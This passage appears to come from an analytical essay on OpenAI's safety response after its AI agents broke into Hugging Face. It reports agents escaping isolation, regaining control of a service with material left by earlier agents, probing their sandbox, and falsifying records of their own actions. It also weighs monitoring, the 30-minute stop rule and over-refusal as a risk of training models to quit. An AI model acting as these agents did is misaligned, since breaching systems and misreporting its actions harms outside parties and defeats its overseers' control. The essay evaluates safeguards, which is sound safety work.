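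| Train models to stop or ask when a task is broken, and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Future models | Persistence and the influence of other agents |
| Monitor reasoning and actions | All training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The gap in monitoring |
| Isolate research systems and restrict internet access | Research systems, most strictly for high-risk work | Escape by any route, whatever the motive |
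| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | The latest models intended for release | No single cause; it gave staff time |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold in August, and that it was checking other work case by case before letting it resume. The temporary hold was broad at first and gradually narrowed.

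Nearly all of the response fell on OpenAI's own researchers. ChatGPT's users kept the product they had, though they may have had to wait longer for new models. OpenAI estimates that the ongoing monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors, even though detectors that need little computing do the first screening and pass only suspicious activity to detectors that need more.

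The 30-minute rule may be the most important change for its size. Staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. Foreign regulators took the same position as the new rule on the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. If the June alert counted as severe, the rule would have required staff to pause the run, because they had confirmed that the agents' activity was real.

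The rule applies only to alerts such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary. In August, it still relied on people to stop the run, though OpenAI was working on a system that would do so automatically if nobody responded. If most alerts are false, staff may get into the habit of clearing them just before the deadline.

OpenAI has a more direct argument for the monitoring. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which is plenty of time under a 30-minute rule. However, OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so it's not very surprising that they do well on it. The agents also tended to write down their plans, and the same behaviour would be harder for the monitors to detect in a model that didn't.

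### Why the next incident may look different

OpenAI wrote in August that "future incidents may not resemble this one," and it prioritized techniques that would also work against unfamiliar problems. It described the break-in as a rare coincidence of impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Removing any one of these factors might prevent an exact repeat, but the others can still cause trouble separately or in other combinations.

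Withdrawing one test and locking away one model were reasonable first steps, but they wouldn't have prevented any of the following three events. An agent that needed a protein database wrote the first note in May, during an exercise unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems without using a message board. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model, from the same family as its planned Astra model, regained control of the software service using material that earlier agents had left behind.

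Teaching models to stop safely looks like the best of the targeted measures because it addresses a condition that several incidents share. The protein task was impossible too, and in one of Anthropic's cases the model tried repeatedly to end a broken test and couldn't. Teaching models to give up when they should could prevent failures very different from the attack on Hugging Face.

A very hard task looks the same as an impossible one until somebody solves it. If OpenAI rewards its models too generously for stopping, they will abandon work they could have finished, which is a kind of over-refusal. They would also do worse on capability tests, which might lead OpenAI to underestimate what they can do. The company still describes persistence as valuable, so it has to teach models to keep trying within limits. It's not obvious how well this training will carry over to situations it didn't include.

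The main reason to add isolation and monitoring is that they don't depend on the model getting this right. They are the closest of these measures to a broad restriction, and they burden a lot of research that would never have gone wrong. Because no one can say much about the next incident, I expect most outside reviewers would accept that burden.

### What the public account left out

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost no direct quotations from the models' reasoning and nothing about how employees reasoned. He also thinks OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as an ordinary engineering matter. The complaint about the models is a little harsh, because OpenAI's accompanying post quotes their reasoning at length. The complaint about employees is stronger, because two groups of staff saw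 warnings and the work went on. Preventing a repeat would require outsiders to know how those employees interpreted the warnings. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

The technical report also omits the exact instructions the agents received, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Anthropic's replays showed that instructions can matter a great deal. Without the wording, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's agents ignored a clear limit or were never given one.

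Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked for "radical transparency" in July, including releasing details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI had reasons to be careful, since a full technical account could help attackers. It also faced legal risk. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company two days before the report came out, and outside lawyers were closely involved in its response. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post published the same day says "should have".

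The outside review filled some of the gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment, but used OpenAI's models for free in their analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

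Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings but acknowledge limits to their review. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to search it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in the attack. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of their own actions, apparently as small experiments. The investigators also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

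More importantly, their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and the planned remedies. They could therefore establish what the agents did between 7 and 13 July but not judge whether OpenAI's response would work.

### Evidence since August

OpenAI has put many of the promised measures in place. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Safety* news page has a 9 November entry for Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, which fits a promise in the August report. By 18 November, the company was monitoring all internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

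Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI can halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. When a person has to give that instruction, the decision may therefore take much longer than halting the output.

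As with the potassium chloride inspections, this is better evidence that the measures exist than that they prevent harm. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the most direct test, in which the company had its strongest models attack the rebuilt environment and they found weaknesses. This is a much tougher check than repeating the route that agents used in July, and a much better way to discover weaknesses than another break-in. The fact that the models found weaknesses also makes it likely that some remain.

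The absence of another attack on this scale would so far be only weak evidence that OpenAI's changes worked. If such incidents happened once a year on average, the chance of five months without one would be about two-thirds, even if OpenAI had changed nothing. The company also paused much of the riskiest work for part of that period, so there were fewer chances for an incident.

Tracking milder behaviour would show sooner whether the retraining had worked. OpenAI's records showed agents probing their surroundings more and more often as the research model's training went on. If the rate of probing stayed flat or fell during the training of newer models, on tasks that included some impossible ones, that would be fairly good evidence that the retraining had addressed the cause. OpenAI would need to count attempts that the new barriers blocked as well as those that succeeded, since better isolation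 could otherwise hide continued attempts to get out.
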